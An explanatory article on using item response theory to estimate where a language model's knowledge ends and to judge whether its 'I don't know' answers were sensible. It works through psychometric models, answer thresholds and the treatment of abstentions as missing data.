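# Using item response theory to map where a model's knowledge ends

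## Ability, difficulty and the knowledge boundary: the basic terms

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place test takers and test questions on one scale, so that the gap between a test taker's ability and a question's difficulty gives the chance of a right answer. It comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, and examiners use it to build and score tests such as the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT (Lalor, Wu and Yu, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, 2016). Over the past decade, researchers have also fitted it to the answers of language models.

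A language model sometimes responds to a factual question with "I don't know". Whether it should have depends on whether its answer would have been right, which nobody can check because it didn't give one. The chance that it would have been right can be estimated instead. If item response theory (IRT) can estimate this well for each model and question, it can mark roughly where a model's knowledge ends, and an observer could then tell a sensible "I don't know" from a needless one.

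### Why a percentage is not enough

IRT starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item (a test question and its answer key). A cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented example.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
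| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

The percentages rank the four models sensibly as long as every model answers all six items. But items 1 to 3 are easy (11 right answers out of 12) and items 4 to 6 are hard (3 out of 12). If A were scored only on the hard items and D, the weakest of the four, only on the easy ones, both would get 67%. Each percentage depends on both how good the model is and how hard its questions were, and nobody can separate the two from the percentage alone.

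Abstention makes this worse. If C declines the three hard items, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 50% to 100%, though it knows no more than before. Even a fair percentage describes the whole test, so C's 50% does not mean that C had an even chance on item 6.

*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of mercury in a tube is a score, and it becomes a measurement of temperature only because we understand what makes mercury expand. IRT is an attempt at the same kind of theory for test answers.

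### The logistic models, from one parameter to four

The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, needs one number per model and one per item. Ability, written θ (theta), is the model's position on the scale. Difficulty, written b, is the item's position on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P, the probability of a correct answer, is 50% when ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit above it, 88% when ability is two units above, and 27% when ability is one unit below. The plot of P against ability is an S-shaped curve called the item characteristic curve.

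In terms of odds, P / (1 − P) = e^(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item. If two models face the same item, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because b cancels. Rasch based a philosophy of measurement on this property, holding that a comparison between two test takers should not depend on which question the examiner picked. Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers also contains everything the responses reveal about ability, so knowing which items a model got right adds nothing. This is a strong reason to use ordinary accuracy, but it holds only if every item separates strong from weak models equally well.

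The two-parameter model drops that condition. It gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve climbs:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a = 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes the two models much less well. Although both items have the same b, the steeper one (a = 2) is easier than the other for the stronger model and harder for the weaker model. This matters for boundaries because, when slopes differ, the order of items from easiest to hardest is not the same for every model, even when every fitted parameter is exact.

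A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing floor, c, the chance of a right answer for a very weak model. The four-parameter model, which goes back to a 1981 report by Barton and Lord, also has a ceiling, d, the chance for a very strong one. The general form is

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model, setting c = 0 as well gives the two-parameter model, and fixing a at 1 brings back Rasch. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, apply the full form to language models and call d an item's feasibility. A badly worded question could have a low ceiling, since even excellent models would miss it some of the time. (Readers who go to the statistical literature should watch the letters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*,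 use d for an intercept equal to −ab, which has nothing to do with a ceiling.)

Floors and ceilings change what difficulty means. Lalor and colleagues define b as the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between the two ends of the curve. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, that chance is 50%. With a floor of c = 0.25 and a ceiling of d = 0.9, it is 57.5%, and if a = 1, a model reaches 50% about half a unit below b on the ability scale. Anyone who wants to read b as the edge of a model's knowledge therefore needs to know which curve the researchers fitted.

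### Estimating both sides at once

We observe only the matrix, so we estimate ability θ and difficulty b by finding the values that make that matrix most probable. For the Rasch model, we can do this by hand. We start with every ability and difficulty at zero, so every predicted chance of a right answer is 50%. Model A is then expected to have three right answers but has five, so we raise its ability estimate. Model D has two, so we lower its estimate. Item 6 is expected to have two right answers but has one, so we raise its difficulty estimate. We then recompute the predictions and repeat until the expected number of right answers matches the observed number in each row and column. Because each prediction uses both ability and difficulty, a model tested on only the harder half of the items gets a higher ability estimate than it would for the same score on the easier half.

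The toy table also shows where this fails. All four models solved items 1 and 2, so lowering the estimated difficulty of either item always improves the fit, and the estimate goes to minus infinity. Similarly, the ability estimate for a model that gets everything right goes to plus infinity. The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made in advance that most abilities and difficulties lie within a few units of zero. The prior keeps these estimates finite, but the estimated difficulty of an item that every model solved then depends mostly on the prior rather than the data.

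One way to estimate abilities and difficulties is joint maximum likelihood, which fits them all together. If the number of items stays fixed, adding test takers does not make its difficulty estimates converge on the true values, because each new test taker adds another unknown ability. For the Rasch model, conditioning on total scores removes the abilities from the equation. Marginal maximum likelihood, the common modern choice, assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a normal curve, and averages over it. Chen and colleagues explain that the joint and marginal methods give similar estimates when there are many items and many test takers. Language-model data have many items but fewer test takers, and a normal curve is an odd assumption for the models' abilities because, as Truong and Koyejo observe, the "population" of models is whatever researchers chose to evaluate.

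Psychometricians use "item calibration" to mean estimating the item parameters. It differs from probability calibration, which concerns whether predicted probabilities match actual success rates. After item calibration, a new model needs to answer only some of the items. Holding a and b fixed and finding the θ that best fits its answers puts models that answered different questions on the same scale.

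That scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so no data could distinguish the two versions. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged. (Rasch fixes the unit by setting a to 1.) Researchers set the zero and the unit by convention, most often by giving ability a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 on the scale of Lalor and colleagues means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the people who took their test. Zhou and colleagues report abilities well above 3.0 for their top models and difficulties that rarely exceed 1.0, but where those numbers fall depends on the 12 models in the study. A value of θ therefore doesn't show by itself that a model knows a lot, but the chance of success, which comes from the gap between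 θ and b, is the same under any convention.

### How precise the estimates are

Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, where the information is a²/4, and it shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of ability, which is the typical error in the estimate, is 1 divided by the square root of the total. So 100 items with a = 1 and an even chance of success give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. If the model has a 99% chance on each of those items, the total and the standard error are both about 1. Guessing also reduces information. Under the four-parameter formula that Zhou and colleagues give, an item with a = 1, a floor of 0.25 and a difficulty that matches the model's ability provides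 0.15 instead of 0.25.

A verdict on a single question, though, depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulty estimate has its own error. That error depends on how many models were tested, however many items the benchmark has. In the best case, where a = 1, the abilities are known exactly and every model has an even chance on the item, 12 models give a total information of 3 about its difficulty, for a standard error of 0.58. For a model with an estimated 50% chance of answering correctly, a range of two standard errors either way runs from 24% to 76%. With 102 models the range is 40% to 60%, and with 1,000 test takers it is 47% to 53%. A prior can narrow these ranges, but only by adding assumptions from outside the item's own answers. A large benchmark with few models gives much more precise estimates of the models' abilities than of the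 questions' difficulties.

Items that a model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly provide the most information about its ability, but they are also the items on which knowing its ability helps least in predicting whether a particular answer will be right.

### What the models assume

This approach rests on four assumptions. One is unidimensionality, which means that a single ability explains the pattern of right and wrong answers. Truong and Koyejo describe how it could fail if two models have the same average score, but one is strong in reasoning and weak in factual recall and the other is the reverse. Predictions from a single θ would then be wrong for both models on many individual questions.

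Local independence means that, once we know a model's ability, its success on one item does not help us predict its success on another. Two questions about the same obscure battle could easily violate this, since a model that had read about the battle would tend to get both right. The assumption is closely related to unidimensionality, because an ability missing from the fitted item response model can leave items correlated in this way. Lalor and colleagues also list the assumption that different test takers respond independently of one another, which is more plausible for strangers on the internet than for models that developers have built from one another.

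Monotonicity means that more ability never lowers the chance of success. Every curve above has this property if a is positive and the ceiling is above the floor.

Invariance means that an item has the same difficulty for every model, so difficulties fitted on one set of models also apply to another. Psychometricians call a failure of invariance differential item functioning. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading test that uses a passage on a topic more familiar to one group of pupils, so that pupils of equal reading ability have unequal chances of answering correctly. For language models, possible causes include exposure to the test questions in training, differences in architecture and the format of the prompt.

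Psychometricians disagree about what to do with an item that does not fit the model. Followers of Rasch discard it because they think it does not measure the same thing as the rest. Others add parameters until the curve fits. Either policy can be reasonable for building a test, but discarding items is a problem for judging abstentions, since users will still ask questions of the discarded kind and the scale will not cover them. When Lalor and colleagues fitted judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, they removed poorly fitting and undiscriminating items round by round. This left no items with the answer "it follows" from the harder of their two sets.

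A person may answer the same question differently on different days, but a language model running at temperature zero, a setting that makes it choose its most probable next word each time, will often give the same answer on every try. When it does, a fitted probability P of 70% cannot be the share of repeated attempts that succeed. P is better understood as the share of models at that ability that would get the item right, which is a weaker statement about any one model.

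### How IRT came to language benchmarks

Lalor and colleagues describe their 2016 work as the first use of IRT in natural language processing. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) lists an earlier use by Hopkins and May (2013), who estimated the relative ability of machine translation systems from human judges' pairwise choices. The early work relied mostly on human responses. Lalor and colleagues took 180 sentence pairs in two sets of 90, and paid 1,000 online workers per set to label whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. After attention checks, they kept the answers of 976 workers for one set and 983 for the other. They wanted a scale for comparing a program with a human population, and found that high accuracy did not always mean high ability.

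According to *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019) were the first in machine learning to study fitting IRT to models' own answers. Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) then proposed leaderboards, or public rankings of models, based on the two-parameter IRT model, and showed that the fit also helped find errors in the answer keys.

After that, the motive was largely the expense of running a model through tens of thousands of questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used IRT to choose small subsets of benchmarks; as few as 100 examples can reproduce the full ranking, according to the short history in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026). Metabench, by Kipnis and colleagues (2025), shortened tests by filtering for informative items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to each model instead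 of giving every model the same short test. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, estimates a model's ability, gives it the item with the highest Fisher information at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats, so weak models get easier items than strong ones. They fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then followed six other models through their training. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the method used a fiftieth as many items as random sampling, yet its results fluctuated less from one training checkpoint to the next and better predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark.

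PSN-IRT, a system by Zhou and colleagues, covers 11 benchmarks and 41,871 items. It uses one neural network to estimate the abilities of 12 models and another to estimate four parameters for each item. It is meant to identify benchmarks that are too easy, saturated or contaminated, and to select smaller sets of items whose rankings agree better with human preference. But it estimates each item's four parameters from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested stability by refitting on random subsets of the data, and the new parameters correlated with the originals at between 0.74 and 0.95. Because these refits left out items but kept all 12 models, they do not show how the difficulty estimates would change with a different set of models.

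*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, includes a one-dimensional item response theory fit that compares a set of word puzzles with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In this fit, the puzzles are generally harder and vary more in difficulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the method to assess the quality of benchmarks.

These projects aimed to rank models, shorten tests or study items. Judging whether a model was right to abstain is a more demanding use of item response theory, because the judgment depends on a single item. In a ranking, errors about single items tend to average out over hundreds of them.

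Recording "I don't know" answers is also a problem. Hofmann and colleagues enter a 1 in their matrix if the model's answer is correct and a 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a confident mistake. A model that often declines to answer will therefore get a low θ, which will then appear to justify the declining. Researchers could leave the cell blank instead, but if the model has some self-knowledge, its estimated ability would then be too high, because it will have declined the questions that it in particular was going to miss. IRT can correct for the difficulty of the declined questions, but not for this selection.

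### The knowledge boundary

The knowledge boundary is the division between questions a model can answer correctly and those it cannot. The difficulty is in the word "can". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey, make it precise by looking at wording. They treat a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs, all the ways of asking for the same fact. A model passes on a given wording if it assigns the right answer a probability above some threshold. This yields four kinds of knowledge:

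- Known under any prompt: the model passes on every wording that the researchers tried.
- Known only under some prompts: at least one wording works, but at least one of those tried fails. In the survey's example, a model reads some misinformation and then agrees that the earth is flat, but gives the right answer when the prompt also tells it to think step by step.
- Unknown to this model: no wording works, although people know the answer. The winner of the 2024 US presidential election is an example for a model whose training data ended earlier.
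- Unknown to anyone: no valid question-and-answer pair exists. Nobody can give the date on which Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars.

Li and colleagues define three nested knowledge boundaries. The outward boundary contains what a model gets right under every wording tried. The parametric boundary contains what it gets right under at least one possible wording, and the universal boundary contains everything people know.

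The survey's definitions consider how one model responds to different wordings of a question, whereas a response matrix normally records how different models respond to the same wording. Each item is one phrasing of one question, so its fitted difficulty applies to that phrasing. A model whose ability is far below that difficulty may still hold the fact and produce it under another prompt. The scale therefore approximates the outward boundary at best, using a single wording of each question. Determining whether a model has the knowledge somewhere in its parameters requires other evidence.

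A question that nobody can answer has no valid answer key, so responses to it can't be marked right or wrong. Suppose a benchmark includes the Mars question anyway, with an invented date as its key. Every model would fail, and the question's column of zeros would look the same as the column for a legitimate question that is beyond all current models. The fit would assign both a very high difficulty. If the key is instead "Armstrong never went to Mars", the question has an ordinary right answer, and a model that corrects the premise has answered it rather than abstained.

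### Abstention and refusal

Abstention here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, though the literature often uses the word more broadly. Another survey, *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), defines it as any refusal to answer and considers it from three perspectives: the query (can anyone answer it?), the model (is it confident enough?) and human values (would answering cause harm or involve claiming opinions the model should not claim?). In the survey's formal definition, a system abstains fully if it scores zero on any of the three. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, and partial abstention is possible.

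A policy refusal belongs to the last of those sides. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer, and a high θ would not make its refusal a mistake, because ability has no bearing on whether the model should answer. Any study that compares abstentions with an IRT scale therefore has to remove policy refusals first, but the wording of a reply does not always show which kind it is. Among the types of expression that Wen and colleagues list, one states that the model cannot assist and another that it lacks the knowledge or certainty. "I can't help with that" could mean either. Researchers sort such replies by keywords, with another model or by hand, and a misclassified policy refusal would count as an admission that the model does not know the answer.

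A model may say it cannot answer and then guess, which Wen and colleagues class as partial abstention. A matrix of ones and zeros has no separate value for this, so someone has to decide whether to count the guess.

The remaining abstentions are on answerable, harmless questions, where the only issue is whether the model would have been right. Wen and colleagues hold that a system should abstain if its confidence is too low or if it is likely to return a wrong answer. Most current methods estimate the chance of a correct answer from the model itself, for instance from its output probabilities or stated confidence. A fitted IRT curve instead estimates it from how other models did on the same question and how this model did on other questions.

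## How a fitted curve would judge an abstention

Suppose a model replies "I don't know" to a question that many other models have tried to answer. Judging that reply with IRT would take four steps:

1. Calibrate the items on the answers of many other models.
2. With a and b fixed, estimate θ from the answers the target model did give.
3. Put this θ into the declined item's curve and read off P, the chance that the target would have been right.
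4. Compare P with the answering threshold t, the chance of being right above which answering is better than abstaining. If P is below t, the abstention was sensible.

Hofmann and colleagues carry out steps 1 and 2 in Fluid Benchmarking. Step 3 is possible for a question the target never answered because a and b are estimated from other models' answers to that question. The target should therefore be left out of the calibration, so that its abstention doesn't affect the question's estimated difficulty.

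### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention earns 0. A model with a chance P of being right can expect P − (1 − P)L points from answering. This is more than 0 when

P > t = L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses an equivalent rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t, the threshold. Moon credits the principle to a 1970 paper by Chow on when to reject a case instead of classifying it.

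Nothing in the response matrix fixes L. Someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is, and the decision will differ between a pub quiz and a question about drug doses. Ordinary benchmark accuracy sets L at 0, so t is 0 as well and abstaining can never be the better choice. (Whether a model adjusts to a threshold in its prompt is a separate matter, and Moon's 12 open checkpoints mostly did not.)

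### A worked example

In the two-parameter model, P exceeds t when

b < θ − logit(t)/a, where logit(t) = ln(t / (1 − t)).

Since t / (1 − t) equals L, logit(t) is the natural logarithm of the penalty. For a model with θ = 0.5 and a declined item with a = 1.5 and b = 1.2, the curve gives P = σ(1.5 × (0.5 − 1.2)) = σ(−1.05), or about 26%.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answer items with b below | Expected points from answering this item | Better choice |
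|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.42 | +0.07 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.48 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.23 | −1.96 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −0.96 | −6.41 | Abstain |

The cut-offs apply to items with a slope of 1.5. An item with that slope and a difficulty of 0 is worth answering when a mistake loses 1 point, but not when it loses 3. So the apparent boundary of the model's knowledge moves with the penalty, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

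The cut-off also varies between items because their slopes differ. At t = 0.75, the cut-off for an item with a = 0.5 is about −1.70. The same model should therefore answer an item with a = 1.5 and b = −0.5 (P = 82%) and decline one with a = 0.5 and b = −1 (P = 68%), even though the second item has the lower difficulty. Only the Rasch model, where every slope is 1, gives a single cut-off on the difficulty scale.

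If the estimated θ of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.3, two standard errors either way take θ from −0.1 to 1.1 and P from 12% to 46%. The verdict at t = 0.5 still holds because the whole range is below 50%, but the verdict at t = 0.2 is uncertain because the range includes 20%. If b also has an independent standard error of 0.3, the range for P widens to between 9% and 56%, and the verdict at t = 0.5 becomes uncertain too.

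A model deciding whether to answer could ignore this width, because its expected score depends only on the average of P over the plausible values of θ, which here is about 27%. Someone grading the decision afterwards needs the width to see how easily a better estimate would reverse the grade. The method would therefore need a third grade for items too close to call, and there could be many of them on a benchmark calibrated with a few dozen models.

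### What guessing does to the verdict

On multiple-choice items the curve has a guessing floor c, and the condition P > t becomes

σ(a(θ − b)) > (t − c) / (1 − c).

With four options (c = 0.25) and t = 0.5, the right-hand side is one third, and the cut-off in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.96. For an item with b = 0.8, the floor raises P from 39%, where the model should abstain, to 54%, where it should answer.

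One way to read the 54% is as a 39% chance that the model knows the answer, plus 15 points from its one-in-four chance of guessing correctly when it doesn't. The scoring rule gives the same credit for a lucky guess as for a known answer, so abstaining can be a tactical mistake and still accurately report that the model probably did not know. The 39% is the better figure for finding the edge of the model's knowledge, though this depends on taking the formula literally as "know or guess", and a good fit does not prove that reading correct.

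Under traditional formula scoring, the penalty makes random guessing worth exactly as much as leaving a blank. With four options, the penalty L is 1/3, so t = 0.25, the same as the floor. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) showed that for a test taker who wants the highest expected score, answering under this scoring is always at least as good as omitting. A judge who applied this rule to a four-option benchmark could never count an abstention as the better choice, however hard the item. Conversely, if a badly worded item has a ceiling of d = 0.85 and t is 0.9, even the strongest model should decline it.

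The floor, c, is hard to set. One over the number of options is a natural value, but weak models can score below it when a wrong option is tempting. Estimating c from the data requires many weak models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, compared one-, two- and three-parameter fits to language models' responses and found that the extra parameters did not help, which they attributed to the limited number of test takers.

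### A rate over many items and knowledge of one fact

A more basic objection is that the 26% is a rate across many items. Among items with this curve, a model with this ability should get about 26 in 100 right. But when asked who designed a certain bridge, the model may know the name well or not at all, and its chance of answering correctly isn't 26% in either case.

Psychometricians have long disagreed about what such a probability refers to. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch assigned each person a probability of answering each item correctly. Later work calls this the "stochastic subject" view and contrasts it with the "random sampling" view, in which the randomness comes from drawing test takers from a population. Holland traced the history of both views in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*. Drawing on Holland, Chen and colleagues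 write in their review of IRT that random sampling may be the more solid foundation for statistical inference. This is a problem here, because judging one model's abstention on one fact requires the stochastic subject view.

Researchers can at least test the stochastic reading with language models, because they can ask a model the same question many times. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes IRT fits in which each cell of the matrix holds a count of correct answers over repeated trials instead of a single 0 or 1. These fits assume that, given the parameters, the trials in a cell are independent and have the same probability of success.

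Two models might each decline 100 items, all with P = 26%. If forced to answer, model X would get each item right about a quarter of the time, while model Y would always get the same 26 right and miss the other 74. With one try per item, both would show about 26 ones and 74 zeros, and the fit would give them the same ability. But at t = 0.5, X was right to decline every item, whereas Y was wrong to decline the 26 it would have got right.

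More detailed data would separate them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits IRT to the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, together with its right and wrong answers. For Y, that probability would be near 1 on 26 items and near 0 on the rest. But this method requires access to the model's option probabilities, and anyone who has them for the declined item hardly needs the curve to judge the abstention.

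Another remedy is to let the curve depend on how well a particular model suits a particular item. In the two-parameter model, the more able of two models has the higher predicted chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) removes this constraint by placing models and items in a shared space, so that the distance between them also affects the prediction. The prediction is still a rate, but a more local one, for items that tend to be easy or hard for this model.

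The best reply to the objection is to judge a policy instead of a single item. With L = 1, Y would score 26 − 74 = −48 by answering all 100 items and 0 by declining them all. The curve is enough to show that declining the whole batch was better than answering it, for both X and Y, but not that Y could have scored 26 by identifying which facts it held and answering only those items.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why policies need this kind of comparison. Plain accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the rate of wrong answers over all questions counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus that rate scores it midway between the two. A model could lower its rate of wrong answers by withholding answers at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore track coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk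 (the share of those answers that are wrong). They measure how well a method chooses its abstentions by the share of declined questions that the model had originally got wrong.

IRT can estimate the share of declined items that the model would have answered wrongly, without asking it again, by averaging 1 − P over those items. It can also help detect random abstention, since a model that abstains at random will have about the same average P on the items it declines as on those it answers.

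Results on the answered items can improve the estimate. Suppose Y had answered 20 of its 100 items and got 14 right. At a rate of 26% we would expect only about 5, so it was evidently choosing well. If the 26% holds for all 100 items, about 12 right answers remain among the 80 declined items, a rate of 15%. This result depends heavily on the 26% figure, which must come from an estimate of ability that the model's own choices have not distorted.

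### Abstentions as missing data

That distortion makes the method partly circular, because we use θ to judge whether the abstentions were sensible, but our estimate of θ depends on how we treat them.

Suppose a model faces 100 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. It answers 60 and gets 39 right. It tends to abstain on items it would get wrong, so it would have got only 6 of the other 40 right if it had answered them.

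| Treatment of the 40 abstentions | Right answers | Estimated θ | P for a declined item | Verdict at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as wrong | 39 of 100 | −0.45 | 39% | Sensible |
| Leave them out | 39 of 60 | 0.62 | 65% | Mistaken |
| Use forced answers | 45 of 100 | −0.20 | 45% | Sensible |

The fitted curve gives opposite judgments of the same abstention depending on how abstentions are counted. None of the three figures is close to 15%, the model's actual accuracy on the items it declined. Even when θ is estimated with forced answers included, the curve reflects only the model's general accuracy on items of this difficulty.

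Statisticians classify missing responses by why they are missing. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, give the standard definitions. Data are missing completely at random if the pattern of gaps is unrelated to the responses, missing at random if it depends only on the observed responses, and missing not at random if it depends on the unobserved responses themselves. An abstention for lack of knowledge is almost by definition missing not at random.

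**Scoring abstentions as wrong.** Psychometricians have long disagreed about whether to score a person's missing response as wrong. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, did so for every missing response until 2012. Since 2015 it has treated items a pupil never reached as if they had not been set, but still marks skipped items as wrong. According to Robitzsch's *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (2022), some psychometricians hold that a missing response should never count as incorrect, while others think this is a question about how to score a test, which no model of missing data can settle. Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier, who hold the first view, argue that current reporting mixes up competence with test-taking behaviour, in a passage Robitzsch quotes in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale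 Assessment Data* (2021).

Whether omitted answers are scored as wrong or left out can change how countries rank. In *Nonignorable Consequences of (Partially) Ignoring Missing Item Responses* (2023), Robitzsch reanalysed reading scores from four countries in PIRLS 2011, an international test for primary schools, with Austria fixed at 500. With omissions scored as wrong, the Netherlands had a mean of 540.3 and Germany 537.5. With omissions left out, the Dutch mean fell to 523.4 and the German mean only to 534.2.

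Language models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, a 2026 benchmark of multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, reports abstention rates for eight models on questions where the right answer was among the options. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of responses, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. If abstentions count as wrong, Astra can't score above 37%, even if it could have answered more of the questions correctly.

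If we count the model's abstentions as wrong when judging them, we also assume that it would have answered incorrectly, which is what we are trying to find out. Marking gaps wrong is a fair summary for pupils who skip questions because they don't know the answers. If we count the calibration models' abstentions as wrong too, the items they avoid look harder and P comes out even lower.

Most software leaves abstentions out of the fit by default. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* adds up the likelihood over observed cells only, and warns that gaps which are not random may still bias the estimates. Truong, Tu and colleagues also mask empty cells, but theirs are empty because not every model took every question. Such gaps are much less likely to bias the estimates than gaps left by a model choosing which questions to answer.

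Researchers can collect forced answers by asking again with the option to abstain removed. These answers fill the gaps with real data and are the best basis for estimating θ, provided the model answers as it would have if it had chosen to answer. They also make the curve partly redundant, since a forced answer to a declined item is more direct evidence about that item than any P from the curve. The curve is still useful if only some items have forced answers.

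**Modelling a tendency to respond.** In 1983 the psychometrician Frederic Lord suggested that whether people answer depends on their "temperament" as well as their ability, and Holman and Glas built this into a family of IRT models in 2005. Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, developed a version that sorts test takers into a small number of classes instead of assuming that ability follows a normal curve. Each item has two equations:

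logit P(right) = αU − β

logit P(responds) = γ₁U + γ₂V − δ

U is ability and V is the tendency to respond. The coefficient γ₁ shows whether people with higher ability are more likely to answer the item than others with the same tendency to respond. If γ₁ is zero for every item, a blank carries no information about ability and we can leave it out.

Bacci and Bartolucci applied this to 1,217 applicants to the economics faculty of an Italian university in 2011. The entry test had 36 multiple-choice items and penalised wrong answers more than blanks. Applicants left 8.9% of the verbal items blank, 14.6% of the logic items and 38.5% of the mathematics items. The model fitted clearly worse when it assumed that ability had no effect on whether applicants answered. The effect was statistically significant for only 14 of the 36 items: 10 in mathematics, three in logic and one in verbal comprehension.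 On all 14, abler applicants were more likely to answer. On the other 22, a blank gave little information about the applicant's ability.

V, the separate tendency to respond, mattered for 32 items. About 13% of applicants had a very strong tendency to respond, and neither type of school, final school mark nor sex clearly predicted it. Leaving out the blanks would have put 19% of applicants in the top ability class, compared with 28% in the full model, and made the difficulty estimates less precise.

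A separate tendency is plausible for language models too, given the spread in the Arctic results, but it may not be a stable trait. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option can make a model abstain on problems it can solve, so V would describe a model and its prompt together. The fit also needs three more parameters per item, and few response matrices have close to 1,217 rows.

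A more serious problem is that Bacci and Bartolucci assume that, given a person's ability and tendency to respond, whether they answer an item is independent of whether they would have got it right. An applicant who skips exactly the formulas she has forgotten breaks this assumption, and so does the model in the table above, which picked out its weak spots among equally difficult items. The approach can correct for weak or cautious models abstaining more, but it can't detect a model's ability to identify the particular facts it lacks, which is what makes an abstention good.

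### Whether anyone has tried it

No published study appears to have fitted an IRT scale to language models and then used it to grade their abstentions item by item, though several come close.

The closest study to this, *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026), grades stated confidence. Chen, Yu and colleagues gave 20 models 100 questions from MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level medicine, under five prompting styles. They fitted a Rasch model, treating each pairing of model and prompt as a separate test taker. Then they showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was wrong. They compared this estimate with the curve's probability of error, 1 − P, using cross-entropy, a measure that grows as two probabilities diverge. Cross-entropy varied widely among models of similar ability. Telling a model how hard each item was for the whole group brought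 its estimates closer to the curve (Gemini 2.5 Pro's cross-entropy fell from 4.13 to 1.59), but prompting it to reflect on its answer made no significant difference.

This measure treats the fitted P as the truth about each item, so it has the problem of the single fact. Suppose P is 26%, but the model knows the answer and puts its chance of error at 1%. Its penalty is about 3.4, whereas it would have been about 0.6 if the model had repeated the curve's figure of 74%. A model therefore scores well by predicting how it should do on questions like this one, and scores worse if it uses more specific knowledge about the item. The benefit of the difficulty hint is also partly built in, since the hint is an average of the same fitted probabilities used in the score.

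*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies abstentions on single questions to explain them rather than grade them. It uses GPT-4o's confidence and a difficulty score for each question to predict whether the model will abstain. The difficulty score is GPT-4o's own success rate over repeated runs, and doesn't use other models or an ability scale.

In *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, Budescu and Bo (2015) combined IRT with prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses when making decisions, to study how penalties for wrong answers affect human test scores. They found that any penalty biased the scores and that test takers who were averse to risk or loss were hurt most. They examined the fairness of total scores but did not judge whether individual omissions were wise.

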